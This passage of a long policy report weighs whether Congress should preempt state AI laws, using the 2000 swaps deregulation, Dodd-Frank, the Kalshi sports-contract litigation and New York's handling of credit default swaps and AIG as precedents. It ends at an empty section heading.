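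- Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, put the annual cost to small Californian businesses at nearly $16,000. This covers the state's privacy and cybersecurity requirements as well as its rules on automated decisions.
- The Chamber also modelled Colorado's 2024 law as if it applied nationwide and projected a loss of up to 713,000 jobs by 2030. The projection assumes that the law would cut productivity by 1%, and Colorado replaced the law before it took effect.

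The closest comparison for the safety laws is a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) calculates from the official estimate that each of 15 companies would spend 333 hours a year complying. At the $101 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, each company would spend about $33,500 a year. Trade groups called the estimate much too low, and one technology executive suggested up to $815,500 a year. Rinehart describes such figures as "notoriously unreliable."

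Even $815,500 is less than 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue above which SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties. The comparison is rough because SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and the cost of doing so depends on what they have promised. Still, it is hard to argue that current safety laws cost too much for the companies they mainly cover. The argument is more plausible for laws like Colorado's original act, which reached many ordinary businesses that use AI.

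Defenders of preemption can still argue that state laws do little good. Reason (2025) quotes Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, who expects state AI rules to be costly and fail to protect consumers. It is too early to tell whether he is right about the safety laws, since the oldest has been in force for less than a year.

### Rules that are hard to undo

Early rules may also outlast the assumptions behind them. Bullock, who opposes broad preemption, accepts that premature regulation can lock a technology into a bad path and that this strengthens the case for acting early. He considers the worry speculative for now because the state AI laws already in force impose no significant burden.

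Colorado's experience suggests that states can correct their mistakes. Before signing the 2024 act, Polis told reporters that its delayed start would leave "ample time for any improvements" (The Colorado Sun, 2024). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes how a bipartisan committee then recommended the changes that became the 2026 replacement. The correction was easy in one respect, because the original act had never taken effect. Once large companies have paid to comply with a law, they may prefer to keep it as an obstacle to smaller rivals.

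Preemption can also be hard to undo. The three-year ban on internet taxes became permanent, and the CFMA's treatment of swaps lasted nearly ten years. AEI's article argues that a moratorium would push Congress to write a good federal law, since members could no longer use the states as an excuse for doing nothing. Privacy law gives this some support, because 19 states have passed their own laws and Congress has still not enacted a general one. But the derivatives episode is evidence against it because preempting state gambling laws did not hurry Congress into regulating swaps.

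## The case for displacing states only with a federal regime

A third view holds that Congress may remove state laws only if working federal rules serve the same purpose. On this view, Congress's mistake in 2000 was to preempt state derivatives laws without a federal replacement. Judging an AI bill this way means comparing the state duties it removes with the federal duties it creates.

### Matching preemption to federal policy

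Bullock argues that the scope of preemption should match the scope of the federal policy that Congress enacts with it. If Congress required frontier developers to disclose their safety practices and protected employees who report problems, it could preempt the parts of California's SB 53 that deal with disclosure and whistleblowers. It should not use the same bill to preempt state laws on self-driving cars, because nothing in the bill would make those cars safer.

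A larger federal regime can justify broader preemption. For example, states may not impose requirements on medical devices that differ from the federal ones. That prohibition is very broad, but the Food and Drug Administration regulates the same devices in great detail.

Most supporters of the moratorium said that Congress would block state laws first and write a federal framework later. Bullock thinks this order would make a framework less likely, because Congress would already have given away what it could trade for one. It would also stop everyone from learning which state rules help and which only get in the way. He suggests that a two-year limit on preemption might be short enough to avoid this problem. Three years may be too long, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years before he wrote.

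Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, has proposed a bargain of this general kind. As Bullock describes it, Congress would impose slightly stronger transparency duties on AI developers than existing state laws do. In exchange, it would preempt state laws in four categories for three years: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and "mental health." Bullock praises Ball for defining what he would preempt but finds the mental health category much too broad. He does not say whether the trade would be a good one.

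Ball's bargain fits the matching principle poorly. A federal transparency law might replace some state disclosure mandates, but it would not replace the other categories of state law. For example, if the bargain preempted a state law that stops landlords from using software to coordinate rents, a report on a model's safety tests would not protect tenants. The bargain would strengthen oversight of one subject while removing it from others. That could still be worthwhile on balance, but the people who lose protection would not necessarily be the ones who gain it. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a match because it would displace state rules only on the three subjects it regulates.

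### How Congress handled earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins support the same principle with historical evidence. They find that Congress has usually preempted state law on new technologies to stop conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry, to restrain a state whose unusual rules might bind everyone else, or to use federal expertise. It has rarely preempted an entire policy area. Writing the federal rule has often helped Congress work out which state rules to preempt.

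Congress authorized federal car emissions standards before it preempted state ones. California set the country's first limits in the early 1960s, in response to smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers had opposed the limits, and then argued that California was a special case that other states didn't need to follow. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own rules. Congress gave the executive branch power to write federal standards in 1965. It overrode state rules in 1967, but let California seek a waiver to set stricter ones.

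Electricity regulation developed differently. Bullock recounts that cities regulated electricity at first and states began to take over in 1907. Courts then held, most importantly in a 1927 Supreme Court decision, that states could not regulate sales of power across state lines, and no federal agency had the authority to do so. Congress filled the gap in 1935 with the Federal Power Act, which put interstate wholesale sales under federal regulators and left retail sales to the states. The gap lasted eight years even though Congress had not intended it and nobody had promised the industry freedom from regulation.

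These histories show what Congress has usually been willing to pass, which is weaker evidence of what it should pass. Congress may have included a federal replacement only because it needed the votes. Fu and Phillips-Robins accept that Congress has not always struck the right balance, and the airline and internet tax statutes, which are exceptions to the pattern, have many admirers. Still, the usual sequence has a practical advantage. When industry wants uniformity and other groups want protection, the two sides can trade, and Congress can give each part of what it wants.

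By this reasoning, AI development is the strongest candidate for a federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that developers spend heavily up front and then sell much the same model everywhere, so the savings from uniform rules outweigh the benefits of local variation. In September 2025 they did not think a federal rule was urgent, because conflicts between state rules on development were still hypothetical. California, New York and Illinois have since acted, but the conflict between state rules remains small.

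### What Congress did about swaps in 2010

After the financial crisis, Congress chose replacement. The Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed on July 21, 2010, gave the CFTC authority over most swaps and the SEC authority over swaps based on a single security or a narrow group of them. It created four main duties:

- **Clearing.** Parties must send many standard swaps through a clearing house. Businesses that use swaps to hedge commercial risks can generally opt out.
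- **Reporting.** Parties must report their swaps to a data repository that regulators can search, and the public can see the prices of many trades.
- **Margin.** Dealers and large financial firms must exchange collateral on swaps that do not go through a clearing house.
- **Registration.** Swap dealers must register with a federal regulator, hold capital and follow rules on how they treat customers.

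Dodd-Frank did not return swaps to state regulation, and it barred states from regulating them as insurance. State insurance law had survived the CFMA, and in September 2008 New York announced that it would regulate covered credit default swaps as insurance from the following January. It suspended the plan in November, after federal officials announced their own plans for the market. Dodd-Frank then added a clause to the Commodity Exchange Act providing that a swap "shall not be considered to be insurance" and "may not be regulated as an insurance contract under the law of any State." Congress wrote a similar clause for the swaps that the SEC regulates.

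The federal swap rules match the displaced state insurance law fairly well. An insurance regulator would mainly have made sellers of protection hold enough money to pay claims, and federal margin and capital rules serve the same purpose. The rules match state gambling law much less well, because Dodd-Frank did not require the buyer of a credit default swap to own the debt, so naked swaps remained lawful. People who share Stout's view of the crisis will think Congress replaced the less important of the two state laws, though those who doubt that gambling law ever restrained the market will not mind its absence.

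Congress gave the agencies 360 days to write most of the federal rules, but the agencies missed that deadline by years.

| Federal rule | First compliance date | Time since the CFMA | Time since Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer registration and first trade reports (CFTC) | December 31, 2012 | 12 years | 2 years 5 months |
| Clearing of standard interest-rate swaps and credit default swap indices | March 11, 2013 | 12 years 3 months | 2 years 8 months |
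| Margin on uncleared swaps, largest firms | September 1, 2016 | 15 years 8 months | 6 years 1 month |
| Dealer registration for swaps on single securities (SEC) | November 1, 2021 | 20 years 10 months | 11 years 3 months |

The gap lasted twelve years if measured to the first binding duties on dealers, more than two years longer than the wait for Dodd-Frank. Credit default swaps on individual companies, the contracts that most resembled either insurance or a bet, were the last to get a complete regime. The gap was somewhat smaller in practice than these dates suggest, because large dealers had begun to clear credit default swaps in 2009 under pressure from regulators, and the margin rules that bank regulators applied from 2016 covered many swaps on single companies.

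The delay matters for the matching principle because a statute can provide for federal rules to match state law long before those rules take effect. The bar on treating swaps as insurance took effect years before the federal margin rules that served the purpose of state insurance regulation. Little state regulation was lost in the meantime because New York had already suspended its plan. A federal AI law that on enactment displaced state rules already in force would create an immediate gap, and a tight deadline for the federal agency to issue its rules would only partly protect against it.

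### Event contracts and state gambling law

A current dispute over prediction markets tests the third view. People use these markets to trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty* (Porter, 2026), an appeals court decision, gives the example of an earthquake in a certain city on a certain date. Suppose a "yes" contract pays $1 and sells for 5 cents. A shopkeeper in the city could spend $500 on 10,000 contracts and receive $10,000 if the earthquake struck, which would help pay for repairs. Somebody elsewhere could buy the same contracts as a bet.

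Kalshi, the company in most of the cases, runs an exchange that the CFTC approved in 2020 after a nine-month review. An approved exchange does not need permission for each new contract; it certifies to the CFTC that the contract complies with federal law and can begin trading it the next business day. In January 2025, Kalshi began to offer contracts on sports, including point spreads and the opening song of the Super Bowl halftime show. According to *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (Nelson and Lee, 2026), sports accounted for more than 90% of its trades in 2025 and 95% of its revenue. The company advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states."

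State gambling regulators ordered Kalshi to stop offering the contracts. New Jersey said they broke its ban on betting on college sports, and Nevada said Kalshi was running a sports book without a licence. Kalshi sued both states, arguing that the Commodity Exchange Act (CEA) preempts their gambling laws for contracts traded on a federally approved exchange.

Kalshi argues that its contracts fall under the CEA, so the explicit clause of 2000, which displaced gambling law for contracts outside the CEA, does not resolve the dispute. Kalshi relies instead on the CFTC's "exclusive jurisdiction", which Dodd-Frank extended to swaps on approved exchanges. Dodd-Frank's very broad definition of a swap includes a contract under which payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence." The result of a football game has such consequences for sponsors,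 broadcasters and the host city. Kalshi can also point to a provision that lets the CFTC ban event contracts involving "gaming" if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The argument is that Congress would hardly have given the CFTC that choice if every such contract were already a matter for the states.

The states reply that Congress never meant to legalise sports betting nationwide through a law regulating Wall Street. When Congress passed that law in 2010, it left in force the ban on state-authorised sports betting that the Supreme Court later struck down in *Murphy*. It would have been strange to keep that ban while opening federal exchanges to the same bets. The broad definition of a swap would also cover too much. Judge Roth, dissenting in *Flaherty*, noted that a bet on a neighbourhood ping-pong match has a potential financial consequence for the people who made it. Federal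 law generally forbids ordinary people to trade swaps off an approved exchange, so on a literal reading anyone who placed a casino bet would be committing a felony.

### How the appeals courts have ruled

Three federal appeals courts have decided the issue, and they disagree about more than the result.

| Court and date | Winner | Are sports contracts swaps? | Does the CEA displace state gambling law for swaps on an approved exchange? |
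|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit, April 6, 2026 | Kalshi | Yes | Yes, by implication |
| Ninth Circuit, August 28, 2026 | Nevada | Probably not | Yes, expressly |
| Sixth Circuit, September 25, 2026 | Ohio and Tennessee | No | No |

The Third Circuit ruled for Kalshi by two votes to one. The majority defined the relevant field as trading on approved exchanges, which Congress has long regulated, and not as gambling, which states traditionally regulate. Under that definition, state gambling law looked like the patchwork that Congress created the CFTC to end. Porter dismissed the ping-pong example as far-fetched and noted that the CFTC and SEC can refine the definition of a swap. The ruling only kept a preliminary injunction in place, for which Kalshi needed to show a "reasonable" chance of winning, which in that circuit can be less than 50 percent.

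The Ninth Circuit agreed with Kalshi that states may not regulate swaps on an approved exchange, but found that sports contracts are probably not swaps. Judge Nelson wrote that in ordinary speech, the Super Bowl is an event and a team's victory is its outcome. He also compared two bets on the Las Vegas Raiders to win by more than 7.5 points, one at a casino's sports book and one on Kalshi. In both cases, the customer risks money on the same result and wins more than the stake if it happens, so the court considered both sports bets.

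The distinction between an event and its outcome is not very convincing by itself, since people call an election victory or a bankruptcy an event. The argument from context is stronger, because Congress has passed several detailed statutes on gambling and seems unlikely to have overturned the states' role with a general phrase in a definition.

Tupikova (2026) reports in *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law* that the Sixth Circuit held that the contracts are not swaps and that, even if they were, federal law would not shield them from state gambling law. The Fourth Circuit, which heard a similar case from Maryland in May, was not among the three circuits that law professor Steve Vladeck counted in November in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026).

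The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether to take up the issue. New Jersey petitioned for review on September 2, and Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia support it, according to Tupikova's *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (2026). Garman, in *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions*, counts three petitions and warns that one would not let the Court reach express preemption. Kalshi urged the Court on December 7 to deny New Jersey's petition, arguing that new CFTC rules made review premature, according to CoinLab's *Kalshi asks Supreme Court to deny New Jersey's petition* (2026).

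Those rules are part of a federal effort to settle the matter without the courts. In October, the CFTC and SEC excluded traditional gambling products from the definition of a swap and proposed to classify event contracts as swaps. This answers the objection about casino bets, but the same bet on the Raiders would be a swap on Kalshi and a wager at a casino. Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling* reports that Kalshi has asked the full Sixth Circuit to reconsider its ruling in light of the proposals. In late October, the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. Vladeck writes that Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies a day later.

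### Whether light federal rules count as a replacement

Under the Third Circuit's reading, sports contracts have a federal regulator, the CFTC. An exchange must pass a long review before it opens, and the CFTC can investigate the exchange or prohibit a contract. In that formal sense, sports contracts differ from swaps after 2000.

But the CFTC had made little use of its powers over these contracts. After Dodd-Frank, it adopted Rule 40.11, which bans event contracts involving gaming. Read literally, that rule was stricter than the law of the many states that license sports betting. Yet by April 2026, more than a year after Kalshi's sports contracts began trading, the CFTC had not reviewed or prohibited any of them, and the Third Circuit acknowledged that the agency had chosen not to enforce the rule against them. A federal court had blocked New Jersey from enforcing its own ban since April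 2025, so neither the state nor the federal ban was being enforced there.

Kalshi argues that Congress wanted it this way. Its lawyer told the Fourth Circuit that the self-certification system was meant to be passive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi's Contracts, CFTC Action Draw Scrutiny in Maryland Appeal* (2026). The argument is reasonable, because if only strict federal rules could replace state law, Congress could never decide that states had regulated too much. In the airbag case, the Supreme Court let a flexible federal standard displace a stricter state-law duty.

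The airbag regulators, however, had chosen that flexibility deliberately, while the CFTC made no comparable decision behind its inaction on sports contracts. Congress had not made the specific judgement that Bullock requires for deregulatory preemption either, since it named gaming as something the CFTC might need to prohibit. An agency's inaction is weak evidence that anyone weighed the state rules and found them unnecessary.

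The two sets of rules also serve different purposes. Federal exchange law mainly covers manipulation, orderly trading and whether traders get paid. Roth describes state regimes that protect the public from gambling addiction and use taxes on betting to fund public programmes. Some states also ban bets they consider harmful, as New Jersey does for college sports. Even an energetic CFTC would need new kinds of rules to replace the state protections, and it has no power to replace some things, such as the tax revenue.

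The CFTC has begun to write federal rules for these markets. From January 29, 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities, as Tupikova reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). On December 4, the CFTC approved a rule for judging whether individual contracts are in the public interest. Tupikova's *CFTC Final Rule Sets Public Interest Test for Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that the rule defines gaming, lists factors for sports contracts and takes effect on February 8, 2027, about two years after Kalshi entered the sports market. Whether the rule amounts to a replacement for state regulation will depend on whether the CFTC ever uses those factors to refuse a popular contract.

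The new rule may also weaken the states' position in court. Nelson and Lee relied partly on the existing ban in Rule 40.11, and Lee, in a separate opinion, doubted that the statute itself bars all gaming contracts. The CFTC has replaced that ban with a case-by-case test, which removes one of the Ninth Circuit's reasons for ruling against Kalshi. By loosening its own rules, a regulator can therefore strengthen the argument that states may not apply theirs.

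The prediction-market cases suggest that the matching principle for AI legislation should compare duties and their enforcement, because a grant of federal jurisdiction may not lead to either. A bill could give an agency exclusive authority over frontier models but let it decide whether to act. Such a bill could satisfy a loose version of the principle and still leave developers with no binding obligations.

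## Whether preemption created the gap in oversight

When officials were trying to rescue AIG in September 2008, they knew it had sold almost half a trillion dollars of credit default swaps. But they did not know how many swaps other firms had sold on AIG itself, so they could not tell who would suffer if it went bankrupt, as Dinallo told the Senate a month later. Nobody was responsible for collecting that information for the whole market, and no general rule required sellers of swaps to hold money in reserve to cover them.

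Preemption is one of four possible causes of this gap in oversight. In the CFMA, Congress displaced state gaming and bucket-shop laws and also excluded swaps from most federal regulation. The states kept their insurance laws but chose not to apply them to swaps. Some federal regulators had power over firms that sold swaps but made little use of it.

### Gambling law in the courts before 2000

There is little sign that state officials ever used gaming or bucket-shop laws against swap dealers. Dinallo's *Testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010) describes uncertainty about whether derivatives broke these laws but mentions no prosecution. Private parties did invoke the laws in court, although the clearest example involves currency trades rather than swaps.

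In *Salomon Forex Incorporated v. N Tauber*, Niemeyer (1993) held for a federal appeals court that New York's bucket-shop law banned "only sham transactions." Laszlo Tauber, a Virginia surgeon worth more than half a billion dollars, had made 2,702 trades in currency futures and options with Salomon Forex over two and a half years. After the Swiss franc fell in 1991, the firm billed him for almost $26 million. He refused to pay, arguing among other defences that the trades were illegal under the New York law. The court rejected that defence and upheld the judgment against him. Only four of the contracts had led to a delivery of currency, but they had created legal obligations to take delivery, and the two sides had closed them through further trades with each other rather than settling them by prices on another market.

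The court did not treat the New York law as preempted, so the case shows how a modern court might read that law in the absence of preemption. On this reading, many credit default swaps would probably have been safe from a gambling defence. McCall explains in *Gambling on Our Financial Future* that the buyer typically agreed to deliver a bond in return for its face value. A buyer who owned no bond could acquire one after the default, and the seller had to accept it. Swaps settled in cash were more exposed because they involved no delivery. One reported case also cannot show how many customers threatened a gambling defence to settle a debt for less.

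McCall, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, argues that preemption removed a valuable check, because state courts had long experience of telling hedges from bets. In a 1905 case, a cotton broker sued some manufacturers over losing trades and produced letters stating that both sides intended delivery. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to enforce the trades because their bills, unlike those for genuine orders, didn't give the weight of the cotton or the plans for delivery. In 1857 the highest court in Massachusetts had considered a contract closely resembling a covered credit default swap, a promise to compensate a shareholder if his company missed its dividend, and held that it was not a wager.

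These decisions are good evidence against the complaint that judges cannot recognise a hedge, but they do not make gambling law a form of oversight. The cotton trades reached a court only after they had gone wrong, and no official had checked beforehand whether the manufacturers could pay. At most, the risk of losing in court would have made naked swaps less attractive and kept that part of the market smaller.

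State legislators who specialised in insurance thought this effect was large. In *Statement of the National Conference of Insurance Legislators*, Morelle (2009) told Congress that it had "erred" in preempting the gaming and bucket-shop laws, because the CFMA had let naked swaps grow to 80% of a $54 trillion market. He did not estimate how many naked swaps there would have been if the state laws had stayed in force.

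### New York's insurance opinion

Insurance law was a much better tool for the states, because an insurance regulator can make a seller hold reserves before anything goes wrong. The CFMA did not preempt insurance law. Under New York's definition, a contract is insurance only if the person it protects has a "material interest" that the insured event would harm.

In 2000 the New York Insurance Department was asked whether credit default swaps were insurance if payment was "not dependent upon the buyer having suffered a loss." The department answered that they were not. Dinallo, who became superintendent in 2007, thought the question had been "very carefully crafted" to describe only naked swaps. Market participants nonetheless took the answer to apply to covered swaps too, and Dinallo conceded to the Senate that "the Department did nothing to the contrary."

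The market's reading was more reasonable than Dinallo allowed. McCall points out that a credit default swap does not require the buyer to prove a loss. The question therefore described the terms of a bank's hedge as accurately as those of a hedge fund's bet. New York's government later described the opinion just as broadly. *Governor Paterson Announces Plan to Limit Harm to Markets From Damaging Speculation* (2008), a press release from the New York State Executive Chamber, stated that the department had ruled in 2000 that "all credit default swaps were not insurance."

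In 2004 the state legislature made the position harder to reverse by adding credit default swaps to the law on financial guaranty insurance, which protects investors against defaults on bonds. The definition of a credit default swap in the New York State Senate's *Section 6901* includes the words "provided that such agreement does not constitute an insurance contract." This could mean that no credit default swap is insurance, or that an agreement meets the definition only if it is not insurance. In 2010 Governor David Paterson proposed a bill to delete the references to swaps and remove any implication that they were exempt.

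Dinallo told the commission that if New York had tried to regulate swaps on its own in 2000, "it would have been overruled one way or another." He also suggests that Congress did not preempt state insurance law then because the New York opinion had made it seem unnecessary. In 2010 Congress did bar states from treating swaps as insurance, which gives his guess some support. Still, nobody had overruled New York in 2000, and Dinallo accepts that his department was "part of the decision to deregulate."

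### The plan to regulate covered swaps

Dinallo began warning publicly about credit default swaps in May 2008. On September 22, days after the federal government rescued AIG, his department announced that covered swaps were insurance after all. It planned to let only licensed financial guaranty insurers sell them in New York from January 1, 2009. The plan did not affect existing swaps, and naked swaps remained outside the department's authority.

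Simpson Thacher's *New York State to Regulate Certain Credit Default Swaps as Insurance* (2008), a law firm's note to clients, describes the rules sellers would have faced. The department wanted to raise an insurer's minimum surplus, the amount by which its assets exceed its liabilities, from $65 million to more than $150 million. An insurer's exposure to any single source of risk would have been limited to 10% of its surplus and contingency reserves. The swap could have paid out only on a bankruptcy or a failure to pay, and the buyer could not have demanded collateral. The ban on demanding collateral would have prevented the kind of collateral calls that brought down AIG, but it would also have left buyers relying on the insurer's own resources. The circular announcing these rules did not have the force of law, so the department still had to write regulations and invite comments on them.

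*Dinallo backtracks on regulating CDSs* (2008), an article in the trade magazine *Risk*, reports the department's estimate that covered swaps made up no more than 20% of the market. The estimate cannot have been very exact, because Dinallo had told the Senate that nobody had valid data on how many swaps were naked. But if it was roughly right, insurance law would not have applied to most of the market.

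Covered swaps were much more important at AIG. In his 2010 testimony, Dinallo quotes a *Financial Times* article about the $446 billion of credit protection that AIG had sold. European banks had bought about $307 billion of it to hold less capital against assets they owned, and Wall Street firms had bought another large part to hedge mortgage securities. By this account, at least two-thirds of AIG's swaps were covered, which supports Pirrong against Stout in their dispute about who bought them. New York's rules might still have missed many of these swaps. Simpson Thacher expected the plan to change business conducted in New York, and most of the protection had gone to banks in Europe.

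The industry disliked the plan. One chief risk officer told *Risk* it was "the most unworkable and unreasonable suggestion under discussion today." On November 20, Dinallo (2008) announced in *Testimony to the United States House of Representatives Committee on Agriculture* that New York would "delay indefinitely" its plan. Six days earlier, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC had agreed to cooperate on central clearing for credit default swaps, and he expected Congress to legislate. He also thought it inefficient for a state to regulate some swaps as insurance while others fell under a different law or none.

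Dinallo acknowledged in the same testimony that the federal efforts had not yet produced "a completely transparent and fully regulated market." New York withdrew its rules in return for a federal commitment, and the first binding duties on dealers came four years later. This part of the gap did not involve preemption, since Congress had not yet preempted state insurance law.

Dinallo claims that the plan succeeded anyway by prompting federal action. The day after the announcement, SEC chairman Christopher Cox asked for power to regulate the market, and the New York Federal Reserve soon began meeting with dealers. This sequence fits Dinallo's claim, but Lehman Brothers had collapsed the week before and AIG had nearly done so, which gave federal officials ample reason to act. The plan probably did not cause their response, though it may have hastened it.

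### How the bond insurers fared

New York already supervised most of the bond insurers in the United States, which promise to pay investors if a bond defaults. These firms also sold credit default swaps. They were very active in that market before the crisis, and they guaranteed securities backed by subprime mortgages. Their experience gives some idea of what would have happened if New York had treated covered swaps as insurance from the start.

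The department had at first informally allowed bond insurers to guarantee swaps, and the 2004 law approved the practice. Under that law, an insurer could guarantee the obligations of a special-purpose company that had entered into swaps on a pool of debts. In general, no single debt could make up more than 10% of the pool, and the insurer needed a deductible or some other protection against the first losses. These are sensible precautions against one borrower's failure, but they help much less if most of the debts depend on American house prices.

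The required reserves were also small. An insurer had to set aside half of its yearly premiums or a percentage of the amount it guaranteed, whichever was greater. The percentage ranged from 0.55% for municipal debt to 2.5% for debt below investment grade. AIG had sold $79 billion of swaps on risky mortgage securities, so even the highest percentage would have produced a reserve of only about $2 billion. According to the *Financial Times* article, AIG's swaps on such securities had caused losses of almost $30 billion by the end of 2008.

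The mortgage crisis badly damaged the bond insurers. In the autumn of 2007, the department drew up a plan to attract new capital to the industry and help distressed firms. By September 2008, the insurers were doing little or no new swap business, and the department moved to strictly limit their guarantees of mortgage-based securities. Dinallo's testimonies do not include a total for the insurers' losses.

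The bond insurers did not fail as AIG did. Dinallo told the Senate in October 2008 that rating agencies had downgraded them but that they remained solvent and able to pay their bills. He pointed out that New York did not let insurers write policies with collateral calls, so a downgrade did not immediately require them to hand over cash. His assessment was early, and he was the insurers' own regulator, but the ban on collateral calls was a real advantage. State regulation did not stop these firms from making bad bets on mortgages, though it probably gave them more time to deal with the losses.

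### AIG's insurance companies

AIG owned 71 insurance companies in the United States, and New York was the main regulator of ten of them. State law restricted the parent company's use of the insurers' assets, so it could not take their reserves to pay the debts of AIG Financial Products, the unit that sold the swaps. Dinallo argues that this restriction protected policyholders and made the federal rescue possible, because the insurers kept enough value for AIG to repay the government.

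The regulators were willing to relax the rule in an emergency. On the weekend of September 13, 2008, they worked on a plan to let the parent company borrow about $20 billion of surplus assets from its property insurers in exchange for assets that were harder to sell. Dinallo insists that the insurers would have kept enough to pay every claim. The regulators abandoned the plan when AIG turned out to need far more money, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion.

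AIG's life insurers had also taken risks through securities lending. An insurer lends a bond in exchange for cash worth about 102% of the bond's value, invests the cash, and must return it when the borrower returns the bond. AIG's insurers lent through a pool run by the parent company. The pool peaked at $76 billion and put about 60% of its investments into mortgage-backed securities, most of them with the highest credit rating. Borrowers could soon ask for their cash back, long before the securities matured. By 2007, the pool could sell some of the securities only at a loss.

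State regulators began discussing the programme with AIG in July 2006 and started working with the company to wind it down in 2007. They also had the parent guarantee the insurers against losses, first up to $500 million and eventually up to $5 billion. By September 12, 2008, the pool had shrunk to about $58 billion, and the parent had contributed slightly more than $5 billion. The crisis at AIG Financial Products then frightened the borrowers, who by the end of the month had demanded about $24 billion in cash, roughly two-fifths of the pool.

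Dinallo blames the swaps for the run. Relying on his own department's analysis, he maintains that the insurers would have lost money but stayed solvent even without a rescue. He also denies that AIG exploited a regulatory gap by running the programme through its parent company, because he thinks it could have told each insurer to take similar risks in its own programme. He accepts that state regulators let AIG be "too aggressive." When New York later reviewed other life insurers, it found that nearly all had modest lending programmes with conservative investments.

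The securities lending losses weaken the case that state supervision would have kept swap sellers safe. The states had full authority over these insurers and examined their finances regularly, but the insurers still ended up with a large, hard-to-sell investment in mortgages. Like the swap sellers and the federal regulators, state officials trusted the credit ratings. Their main achievement was noticing the problem and starting to reduce it before the crisis, which nobody did for AIG's swaps.

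### The supervisor of AIG Financial Products

New York had no authority over AIG Financial Products, but the federal Office of Thrift Supervision did. The agency regulated savings and loans, which are banks that mainly make home loans, and it became the supervisor of the whole AIG group when AIG bought a small one in 1999. It later told the Senate that it had been responsible for both the parent company and AIG Financial Products. Dinallo thinks the agency was poorly prepared to supervise an international derivatives business because its expertise was in savings and loans.

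AIG had in effect chosen its regulator, and Dinallo sees that freedom as one of three kinds of deregulation that combined to cause the disaster. The others were the exemption of credit default swaps from regulation and a 1999 law that let banks, insurers and investment firms belong to the same group. AIG's top credit rating rested on its insurance companies. The rating reassured buyers of AIG's swaps, even though state law prevented the insurers from backing those swaps. Dinallo believes few firms would have traded with AIG Financial Products if it had been a separate company.

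State regulators can also be more lenient than federal ones. Dinallo cites a *Washington Post* report that 240 banks had switched from federal to state supervision since 2000, while 90 had switched from state to federal. At least 30 of the 240 were escaping federal action against them. Firms that traded swaps might also have sought out lenient regulators if they could have chosen among states.

Other authorities also had some power over the market. Bank regulators let banks hold less capital if they had bought protection from AIG, without making sure that AIG held capital of its own. The SEC could still sue over fraud in swaps based on securities, as WilmerHale's *New York State and the SEC call for Urgent Regulation of Credit* (2008) told the firm's clients. But fraud law does little to stop a seller that sincerely believes it will never have to pay out.

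### How much each cause explains

The causes are easier to weigh by imagining that each had been absent while the others stayed the same.

The federal exclusions explain more of the gap in oversight than any other factor. They covered nearly the whole market, and from 2000 to 2010 they stopped the CFTC and the SEC from requiring dealers to report their swaps. They did not create the gap, because the CFTC's 1993 exemption had already left most swaps unsupervised. The agencies might still have done nothing without the exclusions, since the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC had objected in 1998 when the CFTC merely asked whether its rules should change. But an agency could have changed its mind as the market grew or after the first large losses, whereas under the CFMA only Congress could act.

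The Office of Thrift Supervision's failure to use its federal powers explains much of what went wrong at AIG. The agency could have asked how AIG Financial Products would pay if mortgage securities fell in value, and pressed the company to hold more capital or sell fewer swaps. But it could not have told anyone how many swaps other firms had sold, so its failure explains little of the ignorance about the market as a whole.

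The states' own choices also matter more for AIG than for the rest of the market. Insurance law could apply to perhaps a fifth of credit default swaps, but not to ordinary interest-rate swaps. If New York had applied it to covered swaps in 2000, AIG would have needed a licensed insurer to sell them there. Judging by the bond insurers, that insurer might have taken similar risks with small reserves, but without the promises to post collateral that made AIG's losses so sudden. Congress might also have intervened to protect the market, as Dinallo suspects.

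The preemption of gaming and bucket-shop laws explains the least about the gap in oversight. If those laws had stayed in force and nothing else had changed, still no official would have collected data on swaps or checked whether sellers could pay. Courts would probably have enforced most of AIG's swaps because the buyers were hedging. Naked swaps would have carried more legal risk, so preemption may account for some of the market's growth, but nobody has measured how much.

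Preemption and the federal exclusions were still closely linked, because exclusion alone would have left dealers exposed to state gambling law. The CFMA as a whole therefore bears much of the responsibility for the gap, although its preemption clause alone would have done little to create one.

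## How much unregulated derivatives contributed to the 2008 crisis

The gap in oversight matters as a precedent only if it did real harm. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry into the crisis, concluded in January 2011 that over-the-counter derivatives had "contributed significantly" to the crisis and that the 2000 law was "a key turning point" toward it. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2011), only the six Democratic members supported the commission's conclusions. The four Republicans dissented in two statements.

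The majority named many causes besides derivatives. It described the collapse of the housing bubble as the spark, and it criticised reckless lending, low capital, careless credit ratings and federal agencies that had stopped states from policing mortgage lenders. It also found that regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it." The majority did not estimate how much derivatives contributed.

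The majority overstated how much the CFMA limited the states. It wrote that the 2000 law banned them from regulating these contracts, and Insurance Journal (2011) reported its view that states could not regulate AIG's swaps. But the law left state insurance law in place, and New York chose not to use it to regulate swaps.

### Swaps, mortgage lending and synthetic securities

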